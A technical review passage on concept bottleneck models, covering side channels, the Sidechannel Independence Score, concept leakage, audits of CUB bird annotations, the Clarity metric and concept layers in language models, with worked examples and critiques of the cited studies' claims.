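where σ_Y² and σ_C² are the variances of the noise in the label and the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 features, label noise of 1 and concept noise of 0.1, the limit is 0.10, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, the limit is about 0.5. The advantage comes from lower estimation error, and the example has no approximation error to offset it because it assumes complete concepts.

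The majority vote makes the bird concepts complete artificially, because the resulting 112 values identify the species as long as no two species have identical lists. The bottlenecks' lower accuracy on birds is therefore more likely to come from wrong concept scores. An average concept error of 3.4% means nearly four wrong values per photograph. But a photograph does not always show the features typical of its species, and classifiers that Saralajew and colleagues trained directly on true concept annotations reached only about 37% accuracy. Accuracies of 76% to 80% therefore require more information than the annotated concepts supply.

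### Adding a path around the concepts

If the concepts are incomplete, designers can look for better ones or let other information reach the prediction through a side channel. The concept residual model does the latter in the most direct way:

1. One network maps the image to concept scores.
2. A second network maps the same image to a list of numbers, z, which have no assigned meaning.
3. A third network predicts the label from the concept scores and z together.

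For the crows, z might record some detail of the plumage that separates the two species, which would raise the ceiling from 80% to 100%. But z might also record the species of every bird, including the cardinals that the concepts already identify, and the label predictor could then work without the concepts. Training for accuracy alone doesn't favor either solution. Koh and colleagues also warned in 2020 that, with a side channel, users can no longer cleanly correct one concept, since z may contain the same mistake.

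The Concept Embedding Model, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, proposed as a way past the trade-off, has a less obvious side channel. It replaces each concept's single score with a vector, as follows:

1. An image network produces an internal representation of the photograph.
2. For each concept i, two small layers turn this representation into two vectors of m numbers each. One, cᵢ⁺, stands for the concept being present and the other, cᵢ⁻, for its being absent.
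3. A scoring function reads both vectors and outputs pᵢ, the probability that the concept is present.
4. The model mixes the vectors into pᵢcᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ)cᵢ⁻.
5. A linear layer predicts the label from the mixed vectors of all the concepts.

Suppose a model gives two birds the same probability, 0.9, for "black wing". The "absent" vector is (−1, 0) for both, but the "present" vector is (3, 1) for the first and (3, −2) for the second. The mixed vectors are (2.6, 0.9) and (2.6, −1.8). The explanation shows 0.9 for both birds, but the label predictor receives different vectors and can assign them different species. In one of the paper's experiments, the model displays 28 probabilities but predicts from 448 numbers.

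On a synthetic task called Dot, these models were as much as 45 points more accurate than bottlenecks with one score per concept. Each Dot example has two random arrows and a random reference arrow for each. The concepts record whether each arrow points the same way as its reference, and the label records whether the two non-reference arrows point the same way as each other, which the concepts do not determine. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used six concepts and 256 classes. Six yes-or-no concepts have only 64 possible combinations, so a strict bottleneck could predict at most 64 of the classes. The Concept Embedding Model had no such limit and was about five points more accurate than an ordinary network of the same capacity. As in Koh and colleagues' comparison, the ordinary network was trained without concept annotations, so part of this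 gain may come from the annotations.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that all information in their model flows through concepts, since concept labels help to train every vector. But their results suggest that the vectors carry much more than the concepts they are named after. The vectors for "has white wings" form one cluster for birds with white wings and another for birds without, and within each cluster, birds of the same species lie close together. A linear classifier given the vectors for 28 concepts could also predict CUB's other 84 concepts with 94.3% accuracy. The researchers count this as evidence of interpretability. Some of it may reflect correlations between bird attributes, but the name "has white wings" poorly describes a vector that also reveals the species.

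### A score for dependence on the side channel

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, give a common form for these designs:

p(y | x) = Σ_{c,z} p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z).

Here x is the input, c the concepts, z the contents of the side channel and y the label. For a Concept Embedding Model, z consists of the two vectors per concept. In what Debot and Marra call the default mode, the model uses p(z | x). In bottleneck mode, they replace p(z | x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every input, so only the concepts can distinguish one input from another. One can obtain p(z) by averaging over the training data or by learning it during training.

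The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the two modes predict the same label. If disabling the side channel changes the prediction for 400 of 1,000 test images, the score is 60%. It also limits how much accuracy the side channel can add. The default mode can be right where the bottleneck mode is wrong only if their predictions differ, so

default accuracy ≤ bottleneck accuracy + (1 − SIS).

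In the crow example, a model with an SIS of 95% can be at most 85% accurate if its concept scores contain no extra information. To match the black box's 95% accuracy, it would need an SIS of 85% or less. When concepts are incomplete, no training method can achieve both full accuracy and full independence from the side channel.

The score is easy to understand but can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose a model labels 80% of faces "young" in default mode and 100% in bottleneck mode. Its SIS is 80%, although the concepts alone never change its answer. Researchers should report accuracy in bottleneck mode next to the score.

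Debot and Marra also understate the sampling error. They say that a measured SIS of 60% on 1,000 test cases gives a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. Hoeffding's inequality, which they use, states that the chance of an error of at least ε with n cases is at most 2exp(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.05 gives

ε = √(ln 40 / (2 × 1,000)) ≈ 0.043,

so the interval runs from about 55.7% to 64.3%. An interval of ±2 points would take about 4,600 cases. The mistake does not affect their experiments, but anyone who relied on the example would consider differences of two or three points more certain than they are.

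### When the concepts suffice and the label predictor does not

A model may need a side channel even when its concepts are complete. In Debot and Marra's example, the label is the exclusive or (XOR) of two yes-or-no concepts, so it is 1 if exactly one of them is present. The concepts determine the label, but no linear predictor can compute it from them.

To see why, suppose the model predicts 1 whenever w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b is above zero. To be right when exactly one concept is present, it needs w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. To be right when neither or both are present, it needs b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These two results contradict each other, so a linear predictor gets at most three of the four cases right.

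A side channel solves the problem by computing the missing combinations. It can set z₁ to 1 when only the first concept is present and z₂ to 1 when only the second is, and the model then predicts 1 if z₁ + z₂ exceeds 0.5.

| c₁ | c₂ | Label | z₁ | z₂ | Default prediction | Bottleneck prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
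| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the four cases are equally common, z₁ and z₂ both average 0.25. In bottleneck mode their sum is always 0.5, and the model always predicts 0. Accuracy is 100% in default mode and 50% in bottleneck mode, and the SIS is 50%. If training forced the two modes to agree everywhere, the best linear model would be 75% accurate, while a small neural network on the same two concepts would still reach 100%.

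The linear label predictor causes the 25-point loss in this case. A linear layer is easier to follow than a neural network, but much of that advantage disappears when the layer depends on z. Sometimes it is better to display one more term. The formula c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂ gives the right label in all four cases and is still easy to read.

### Accuracy as the penalty grows

Debot and Marra turn the score into a training penalty. The model minimises

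label loss + α · concept loss + β · D(default prediction, bottleneck prediction),

where D measures how far apart the two predicted distributions are. They varied β from 0 to 5 and plotted accuracy against the SIS. They also rounded every concept score to yes or no before it reached the label predictor, which removes most opportunities to hide information in the scores.

In their first dataset, MNIST-Addition, the task is to add two handwritten digits. The concepts identify the digits, so they are complete. Without the penalty, even models with a neural network as label predictor still relied heavily on the side channel. With the penalty, these models stopped using the side channel and lost almost no accuracy, so a more interpretable solution had been available that training for accuracy alone did not produce.

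On CelebA, where the models predicted whether a person was male, young or attractive from other facial attributes, the concepts are incomplete and a higher SIS came with lower accuracy. The loss can be small at first. The most accurate model with a linear label predictor scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. In the penalised model, named concepts such as grey hair had the largest weights in predicting "young", whereas in the unpenalised model several of the largest weights belonged to unnamed numbers from the side channel. Debot and Marra picked the most accurate penalised model for this comparison, so the loss of 0.19 points is the low end of the trade-off, and closing the side channel completely lowers accuracy further.

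The SIS values without the penalty may also be too low. For those models, bottleneck mode replaces z with an average that the label predictor may never have received as input in training, and its predictions could change for that reason alone. The penalised models learned their replacement for z and were trained to predict with it.

On MNIST-Addition, the models with linear label predictors were either accurate and fully dependent on the side channel or independent of it and very inaccurate. Debot and Marra attribute this to the limits of linear predictors, but the models' output rule also contributes. The model decides separately for each possible sum whether it is correct. For the sum 7, it must accept 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 and reject 3 + 3 and 4 + 4, which a linear predictor can't do for the same reason it can't compute XOR. If the model instead chose the sum with the highest score, a linear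 layer would be enough. For example, each sum k could have the score 2k(a + b) − k², where a and b are the digits. For 3 and 4, the sums 6, 7 and 8 score 48, 49 and 48, so the model would choose 7, and it would choose correctly for every other pair too.

A model whose side channel selects one of several learned logic rules had a similar problem. It was supposed to handle combinations of concepts but failed to learn suitable rules. When Debot and Marra supplied rules from a decision tree, the model became almost perfectly accurate and almost fully independent of the side channel. Much of the apparent trade-off on this dataset therefore came from the label predictor's design and training.

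### Learning from an opaque teacher

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) try to raise accuracy without a side channel. They work with bottlenecks that need no human concept annotations, because a language model proposes the concepts and a vision-language model such as CLIP scores how well each one matches an image.

Tapli and colleagues first had to make sure that the bottleneck constrained the model. In several popular designs, one linear layer turns image features into concept scores and another turns those scores into labels. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, so with enough concepts the model can behave like an ordinary linear classifier on the image features (a linear probe), whatever the concepts are called. Such a model scored over 85% on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with random strings of letters as its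 concepts. Tapli and colleagues therefore added a nonlinear step to the concept predictor, after which irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

They then used distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the outputs of another, called the teacher. Their teacher was a linear probe on the same image features. The bottleneck's final layer learned from both the correct labels and the teacher's scores for all the classes. These scores contain more information than the label alone, for example that a photograph of a husky looks somewhat like a wolf.

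| Dataset | Bottleneck | Bottleneck with distillation | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 82.27% | 85.47% | 91.30% | 35% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 33.64% | 35.44% | 47.33% | 13% |

The improvement is credible because the teacher is a well-matched baseline and the results are averages over ten runs. It is also limited, as expected, because distillation changes how the final layer uses the concept scores but not the scores themselves. Distillation can bring a model closer to the maximum accuracy those scores allow, but it cannot raise that maximum. After distillation, the accuracy gap is still 5.8 points on ImageNet100 and 11.9 on Places365.

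Incomplete concepts are probably not the whole reason for the remaining gap. With the same ResNet image features on ImageNet100, the gap to the linear probe ranged from 1.2 to 5.7 points depending on which vision-language model supplied the concept scores. With the strongest image network, the smallest gap was 0.4 points. The concept names do not explain these differences, so either the quality of the scores must matter or some scores contain more hidden information than others. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that the distilled models still need testing for hidden label information. Until they are tested, the smaller gaps are weak evidence that named concepts can match an opaque model. *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports a remaining gap of 3.45% to a linear probe and finds that bottlenecks built on 512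 random words can be highly accurate.

### Concept layers in language models

Completeness is harder to achieve in language models, because no list of concepts could cover everything that affects the next word. *Concept Layers* (2025) adds layers that project an existing language model's internal representation onto named concepts, and reports that the model keeps its performance. The method adds no learned parameters and aims to preserve agreement with the original model, so it does not test how a model performs when it must learn to predict through concepts from the start.

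Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, ran that larger test at the company Guide Labs. A language model normally summarises the text in a vector h, from which a final linear layer computes a score for every possible token (a word or part of a word). Their concept module splits h into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of vectors for more than 33,000 named concepts. The second, û, is a similar sum for about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own. The third is the remainder, ε = h − k̂ − û. Because the final layer is linear, every token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions.

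Substituting the definition of ε into the formula gives h̄ = h, so the final layer receives the same vector as it would without the module. As with the SENN formula, the split places no limit on what the model can predict. Any restriction comes from training, which randomly drops some of ε, sometimes substitutes the true concepts for the predicted ones, and adds losses for the concepts. By Debot and Marra's standard, both û and ε are side channels.

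To measure the accuracy cost, Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of language model with and without the concept module, across a thousandfold range of computing power. One kind predicts the next token, and the other, a diffusion model, fills in masked tokens. Both models in each pair used the same data and training method, so the baselines are well matched. The team concludes that the module adds a "small, fixed" cost that does not grow with scale.

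The fitted curves suggest that the accuracy gap shrinks as computing power grows. On these curves, a thousandfold increase in computing power reduces the next-token model's prediction error, measured as loss on unseen text, by about 34% without the concept module and 38% with it. The diffusion model's loss falls by about 31% without the module and 39% with it. But Madsen and colleagues point out that the smallest concept models are at an unusual disadvantage. The concept library is the same size in every model, so the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone and only 4% in one with an 8-billion-parameter backbone. Much of the narrowing therefore probably comes from a fixed overhead that matters less in a larger model.

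The curves are unreliable for predicting how very large models will perform. In the next-token pair, the estimated loss with unlimited data and parameters is 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them. If both estimates were right, the concept module would eventually make a language model far better, which is hard to believe because the module only splits a vector into parts. The second estimate is also very uncertain, with a range of about 0.5 to 1.6. The experiments support the claim that the performance gap between models with and without concepts did not grow over the tested range, but they don't support a prediction of its size beyond that range.

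The team's largest model, the 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B, has no matched baseline. It comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* announcement reports that it beats LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B on average with less computing power. These are respectable results for an interpretable model, but the other models differ in their data and training methods as well as in lacking concepts. Steerling-8B's scores on two benchmarks also fell during training because of a poorly chosen masking schedule, which had nothing to do with its concepts. Its final loss was 2.72, higher than the 2.61 predicted from the smaller concept models.

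It is also unclear how much of each prediction the named concepts explain. Madsen and colleagues report that the concept module accounts for 87.6% of the contributions to token scores, but this includes the unnamed concepts. The measure adds up the absolute values of the contributions, so contributions that cancel out still count. For example, if the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the remainder adds 1, the module's share is 10/11, or 91%, although the final score of 1 comes entirely from the remainder.

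The team also tried removing ε in preliminary tests on models with about a billion parameters. This raised the module's share to 100% by definition, but capability fell so much that they kept ε. The models in these tests could still use unnamed concepts, so a language model restricted to named concepts would probably lose even more capability.

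## Leakage: accuracy that the displayed concepts do not explain

In the crow example, American crows and fish crows had the same values for all three concepts, so a model that used only those values could label at most 80% of the photographs correctly. Suppose the model instead gives its label predictor the probability that the bird has a black wing, which is 0.83 for every American crow and 0.79 for every fish crow. A reader would take both scores to mean "probably a black wing" and ignore the difference. But a label predictor that checks whether the score exceeds 0.81 can separate the two species and reach 100% accuracy. The concept scores then carry information about the label beyond what the concepts mean, which is called leakage.

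Joint training can easily produce such a code because the code hardly affects the concept loss. That loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct answer, so lowering a score from 0.83 to 0.79 raises the loss by only 0.05. If the label predictor multiplies the score by 100 and subtracts 81, it gives each crow's true species a probability of 0.88, and the average label loss for crows falls from 0.67 to 0.13.

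A probability passed on in this way is called a soft concept, while a plain yes or no is a hard concept. Rounding both scores to "yes" would erase the code and return the model to 80% accuracy.

### Early demonstrations

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models to grade knee X-rays through a single concept. With joint training, the typical error was 0.44 to 0.50 grades, depending on the concept, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 when the grade was predicted from the same concept's true value. The learned score must therefore have contained information beyond its concept. A joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so removing nine of them raised the error by only 0.02 to 0.08 grades.

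Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that joint training caused the leakage, since it lets the label error shape the concept scores. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage without joint training. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so they could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network, given only the first network's probabilities for the two concepts, told odd from even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities depend on how closely a digit resembles a 4 or a 5, which reveals something about its shape.

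Leakage can also make up for a missing concept. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was positive if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, and the model had concepts for only two of them. The true values of those two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875, but a jointly trained model reached 0.999. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that such results can mislead people about the subject being modeled. A leaky score for "increased tremors" may predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremors themselves are a poor predictor.

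Hard concepts are the obvious remedy. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tests them on CUB. Its autoregressive model predicts each concept from the image and the concepts already predicted, so it can learn which attributes occur together. In the table, λ is the weight on the concept loss.

| Model | All 112 concepts correct | Species correct |
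|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint training, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ = 0.01, the model almost never predicted every concept correctly, yet it classified the species about as well as any other model. The hard autoregressive model was only one point less accurate than the best soft model, which suggests that leakage adds little accuracy when the concepts are complete. However, the hard models used a two-layer network to predict the label, while the soft models used a single linear layer. The autoregressive model also trained for 200 passes through the data, compared with 60 for the soft models. Removing leakage may therefore reduce accuracy by more than one point.

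### How to measure leakage

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the label, c the hard concepts, ĉ the soft scores and H the remaining uncertainty. In the crow example, a reader who knows the hard concepts of a crow is left with a 60–40 guess between two species, an uncertainty of 0.97 bits. The soft score removes all of it. Since crows make up half of the photographs, the leakage is 0.49 bits per photograph.

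These quantities are hard to estimate for a bottleneck with a hundred continuous scores, so researchers also use indirect tests. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies a test suggested by Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment, retraining each model after shuffling the concept annotations among the images. The annotations then contain no information about the image or its label, so a model that predicts through the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. By this test, a popular design that takes its concepts from a language model leaks strongly through its continuous scores.

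*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares two linear classifiers, one trained on predicted concept scores and one on the true values. It starts with the concept least correlated with the label, adds the others one at a time, and averages the difference in F1. If the classifier using predicted scores does better, those scores must contain information about the label that the true values lack.

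A low leakage score does not guarantee a good explanation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) estimates how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does. In a single training run, the estimate was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck, 0.098 for a Concept Embedding Model and 0.108 for ProbCBM. A fourth design, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts do not explain its prediction.

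All these measures treat the annotation as the entire meaning of the concept. If a wing is half black, a score of 0.6 may describe it better than the annotator's "yes", but the measures would count the difference between the two as leakage wherever it helped identify the species. How well a measure works therefore depends on the quality of the annotations, which is poor on CUB.

### What the CUB annotations can support

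In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues published the most thorough audit so far of where concept models get their accuracy on CUB. When they predicted species from the true annotations, the best of three kinds of classifier, a small neural network, reached 37.5% accuracy. Boosted trees, a very different method, scored 36% in a closely related test, so the choice of classifier probably isn't the main limit. The concepts are informative, since guessing would give 0.5%, but reported accuracies for concept models are routinely above 70%.

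Most of those models train on class-level labels, the majority-vote values that match the per-image annotations on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the annotations that the crowd workers marked as certain raises agreement to just 84% and discards almost half of the pairs. Saralajew and colleagues give three reasons for the mismatch:

- The part may be hidden. A bird's legs can be behind a branch, but its class-level label still gives their colour.
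- Birds of one species differ. If most of the photographs show males, the majority vote can erase the female's plumage.
- Only one crowd worker annotated each photograph, and some marked features that were not visible.

Class-level labels also allow a shortcut. Each species has its own list of 112 concept values, so a model that recognises the species can output that list and match every label without detecting the individual concepts in the photograph. A model that reported only what each photograph showed would agree with the class-level labels about 82% of the time. The Concept Embedding Model in the audit agreed with the class-level labels 95% of the time, but with what the annotators had recorded for each photograph only 81% of the time. Its high concept accuracy therefore partly reflects its ability to recognise species.

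The same shortcut could explain Havasi and colleagues' best result. Their autoregressive model got all 112 concepts right on 81.4% of photographs and the species right on 81.7%. Such close agreement would be expected if the model identifies the species first and then fills in the concepts to match. Rounding the concept scores to yes or no does not prevent this, because 112 yes-or-no values are more than enough to encode which of 200 species is shown.

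### Accuracy that bypasses the displayed scores

Saralajew and colleagues next tested whether the displayed scores are enough to recover a model's predictions. They froze each trained model and fitted a new linear classifier, called a probe, to its concept scores. If the probe is much less accurate than the model, the model probably uses information that its scores do not show.

| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on soft scores | Probe on rounded scores | Lost with soft scores |
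|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Embedding Model, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 7.2 |
| Standard joint bottleneck, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 3.6 |
| Concept Embedding Model, per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 15.3 |
| Standard joint bottleneck, per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | 1.0 |

The Concept Embedding Model loses 7 points with class-level labels and 15 with per-image labels. The obvious explanation is its side channel, the vectors behind the displayed probabilities. A linear probe on those vectors reached 75.0% and 68.6%, close to the model's own accuracy in both cases, so such a probe can find the information where it exists.

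The 3.6-point loss for the standard bottleneck is harder to explain. If its label predictor receives only the concept scores, it cannot bypass them. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that part of the gap arises because the label predictor was trained together with the image network, whereas they fitted the probe afterwards. The test itself can therefore produce a difference of a few points, which makes the 7-point figure less certain than the 15-point one.

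The table also shows how much accuracy on CUB depends on exact scores such as 0.83 and 0.79. With class-level labels, rounding the scores to yes or no lowers accuracy by at most 0.6 points, so nearly all the species information is in the pattern of yes and no. With per-image labels, rounding lowers accuracy by 5 points for the standard bottleneck and 13 for the Concept Embedding Model. Birds of the same species have different annotations in this setting, so the models cannot simply output a fixed list of concepts for each species, and more of their species information is in the exact scores.

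### How species information enters the scores

To find out how the scores reveal the species, Saralajew and colleagues changed one part of a concept model at a time. They suspected four design choices, namely how much of the image each score can draw on, whether the concepts share one output layer, whether a score can grow merely because the network's features are large, and whether the label error influences the scores. They controlled the first with BagNet, a network whose features each depend only on a small square patch of the image. In every version, a probe predicted the species from the frozen scores, so none could use a side channel. All versions in the table trained on class-level labels.

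| What each score can draw on | Output layers | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image (ResNet-50) | separate | concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | separate | concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | separate | concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | separate | concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| Whole image (ResNet-50) | shared | concepts only | 82.5% | 64.7% |
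| 33 × 33 pixels | shared | concepts only | 77.2% | 20.6% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | separate | concepts and labels | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Shrinking the patch had the largest effect. The images were 224 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel patch might contain a bird's beak but not the whole bird. Limiting each score to a patch of that size lowered the species accuracy recoverable from the scores from 72% to 43%. Most of the species information in the ResNet-50 scores apparently came from a wider view than a single patch. But some concepts legitimately need a wider view. One can't judge the shape of a wing from 9 × 9 pixels, and concept accuracy fell along with species accuracy.

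Joint training, which added the label error, raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. This is the clearest evidence of leakage in the audit, because the scores predicted the species better even though they described the concepts less accurately. Reporting species accuracy alone would have made the change look like a 12-point improvement.

Giving each concept its own output layer, by contrast, improved both measures. Concept accuracy rose by 13 points and species accuracy by 7 with ResNet-50, and by 13 and 22 points with 33-pixel patches. Saralajew and colleagues attribute the gain to their scoring rule, which compares the direction of a feature vector with a learned direction for each concept. If all concepts share one vector, it has to match the directions for both the colour and the pattern of the same wing, and a closer match to one can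 weaken the match to the other.

Every version in the table uses this scoring rule, so the table does not show the effect of feature size. In a separate experiment on a standard bottleneck, removing the influence of size cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4% and hardly changed concept accuracy. The drop is probably avoidable, since the ResNet-50 in the table reached 72% with scores that also ignore size.

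The audit describes the 43% model as carrying about as much species information as the true annotations, which supported 37.5%. This comparison is loose because the 43% model learned from class-level labels, while the 37.5% comes from per-image annotations. When the same design was trained on per-image annotations, its scores supported only 25%. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37% as the centre of a "reference band" that includes both results, but they do not say how wide the band is. They also stress that 37% is not a strict ceiling, because the annotations are noisy and an image network may detect differences too fine for yes-or-no annotations to record.

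They are equally cautious about causes, because they did not test every combination of design choices and replacing ResNet-50 with BagNet changes more than the patch size. The results cover only CUB and do not show exactly how much each source contributes to the accuracy of other concept models.

### Blurring the part a concept names

A score for wing colour should change when the wing is no longer visible. Saralajew and colleagues tested this by blurring the body part that each concept refers to and measuring how far the score fell. They also blurred random areas for comparison.

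For the model with 33-pixel patches, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the correct part lowered the concept score by 0.437 on average, compared with 0.082 for a random area. For the Concept Embedding Model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the drops were 0.034 and 0.017. Yet blurring the correct part changed the Concept Embedding Model's predicted species in 19% of cases, so a user would have seen the prediction change while the concept scores stayed almost the same. Because the two models differ in scale, backbone and image preparation, only the comparisons within each model are reliable.

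The model with small patches often relied on the wrong part too. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, whereas blurring another part lowered the scores of that part's concepts by only 0.135. Each BagNet score can also be traced to the patch that produced it. This patch was close to the head 80% of the time for head concepts, but close to the body only 18% of the time for body concepts. The head is the best guide to a bird's species, and under class-level labels anything that identifies the species also predicts the colour of its belly.

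Training on per-image annotations raised the figure for body concepts to 46% and lowered the figure for head concepts to 59%. The concept scores thus came closer to measuring what their names describe, but the species accuracy recoverable from them fell from 43% to 25%. Part of that fall may come from noise in the single-worker annotations, which more careful annotation could reduce.

### Accurate models with incorrect concepts

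Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, looked for the same problem in models that display only a few concepts per image. Their measure, also called Clarity, combines three quantities: the species or scene accuracy A, the precision P, which is the share of displayed concepts that annotators also marked as present, and the sparsity S, which is the share of concepts left out. Clarity is their harmonic mean,

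3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A),

and a low value of any one of them pulls it down sharply.

Panousis and Marcos took concept scores from CLIP without using any annotations in some models, and from a predictor trained on the annotations in others. In both cases, a further layer selected which concepts to display, and the table includes two ways of training it, called ℓ₀ and Bernoulli. All the models in the table use the larger of the two CLIP networks they tested. SUN is a collection of scene photographs with 102 annotated attributes.

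| Dataset | Source of scores | Selection | Accuracy | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | CLIP | ℓ₀ | 83.2% | 15.3% | 0.33 |
| CUB | CLIP | Bernoulli | 76.4% | 18.2% | 0.38 |
| CUB | trained predictor | ℓ₀ | 80.0% | 33.9% | 0.56 |
| CUB | trained predictor | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 53.8% | 0.72 |
| SUN | CLIP | ℓ₀ | 65.1% | 10.4% | 0.23 |
| SUN | CLIP | Bernoulli | 62.0% | 13.1% | 0.28 |
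| SUN | trained predictor | ℓ₀ | 59.7% | 27.0% | 0.45 |
| SUN | trained predictor | Bernoulli | 56.4% | 34.5% | 0.51 |

The most accurate bird model displays about 51 of CUB's 312 attributes per photograph, but only about 8 of them are correct. The model with the highest Clarity displays about 11, of which about 6 are correct, and is 5.7 points less accurate. Panousis and Marcos conclude that concept models often achieve high accuracy by sacrificing precision, and they treat low precision as a sign of leakage. The CLIP scores on CUB are strong evidence for this. They detected the named attributes barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.565, yet species classification based on them was 83% accurate.

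The trade-off is less uniform than the conclusion suggests. With Bernoulli selection, replacing CLIP with the trained predictor tripled precision and raised accuracy by a point on CUB, but lowered accuracy by 5.6 points on SUN. With the trained predictor, changing the selection from ℓ₀ to Bernoulli lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on CUB and 3.3 on SUN. Good annotations therefore seem to remove some, but not all, of the conflict between accurate labels and correct concepts. These comparisons are among concept models, so they do not measure the accuracy lost relative to a matched baseline.

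High Clarity does not rule out leakage either. The layer that chooses the concepts receives CLIP's representation of the whole image, and its training rewards choices that help predict the label. It could encode the species in its choice of concepts, much as the generator in Lei and colleagues' text model could encode a rating in its choice of words. The bird model with the highest Clarity is 77.5% accurate, about twice the accuracy Saralajew and colleagues obtained from true annotations. It can use 312 attributes instead of 112, which may explain some of the difference.

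Panousis and Marcos also show why ordinary concept accuracy is a poor substitute for precision. Only about 30 of the 312 attributes are present in each of their two example photographs. A model that predicted every attribute to be absent would have a concept accuracy of about 90% on such images, the same as their clearest model.

In a study with 50 participants, people saw the concepts a model displayed and judged whether it had classified the image correctly. Their average trust in a model correlated with its Clarity (0.97) and precision (0.94). The correlation with accuracy was −0.47, but this could be chance because there were so few models. The study measured how often people believed a model was right, not how well they could tell its correct predictions from its mistakes. A persuasive explanation would therefore score well even if it didn't help people tell them apart.

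### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept that a task will need. A model that uses only the listed concepts is therefore inaccurate, and few people will use it. The label predictor also needs information that the concepts lack, so researchers should try to control leakage instead of eliminating it.

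Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Split each concept's representation into a part C̄ᵢ that expresses the concept and a remainder Rᵢ, and let R stand for all the remainders together. Sufficiency requires

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

which means that the remainders supply everything about the label Y that is in the image X but not in the concepts C. Localisation requires that what concept i itself contributes to the label be found in C̄ᵢ, so that a user who changes the concept changes that part and leaves the rest alone. For the crows, a benign model would keep "black wing" as an honest score and record the difference between the two species somewhere else.

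The code of 0.83 and 0.79 is not benign by this definition, because a single number holds both the concept and the hint about the species, and setting it to 1 erases the hint. If a user set every concept to its true value, no extra information would remain, and sufficiency would fail. The argument therefore supports models that keep the extra information separate, but gives little support to the soft scores in which researchers first found leakage.

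Espinosa Zarlenga encourages benign leakage by adding the label loss computed with the true concept values in place of the predicted ones. Storing the concepts a second time does not reduce this loss, so the model should use its remaining capacity for information the concepts leave out. Minimising this loss provably achieves sufficiency if localisation already holds. Localisation itself is supported only by the hypothesis that networks tend to learn the simplest solution and that a localised one is simpler.

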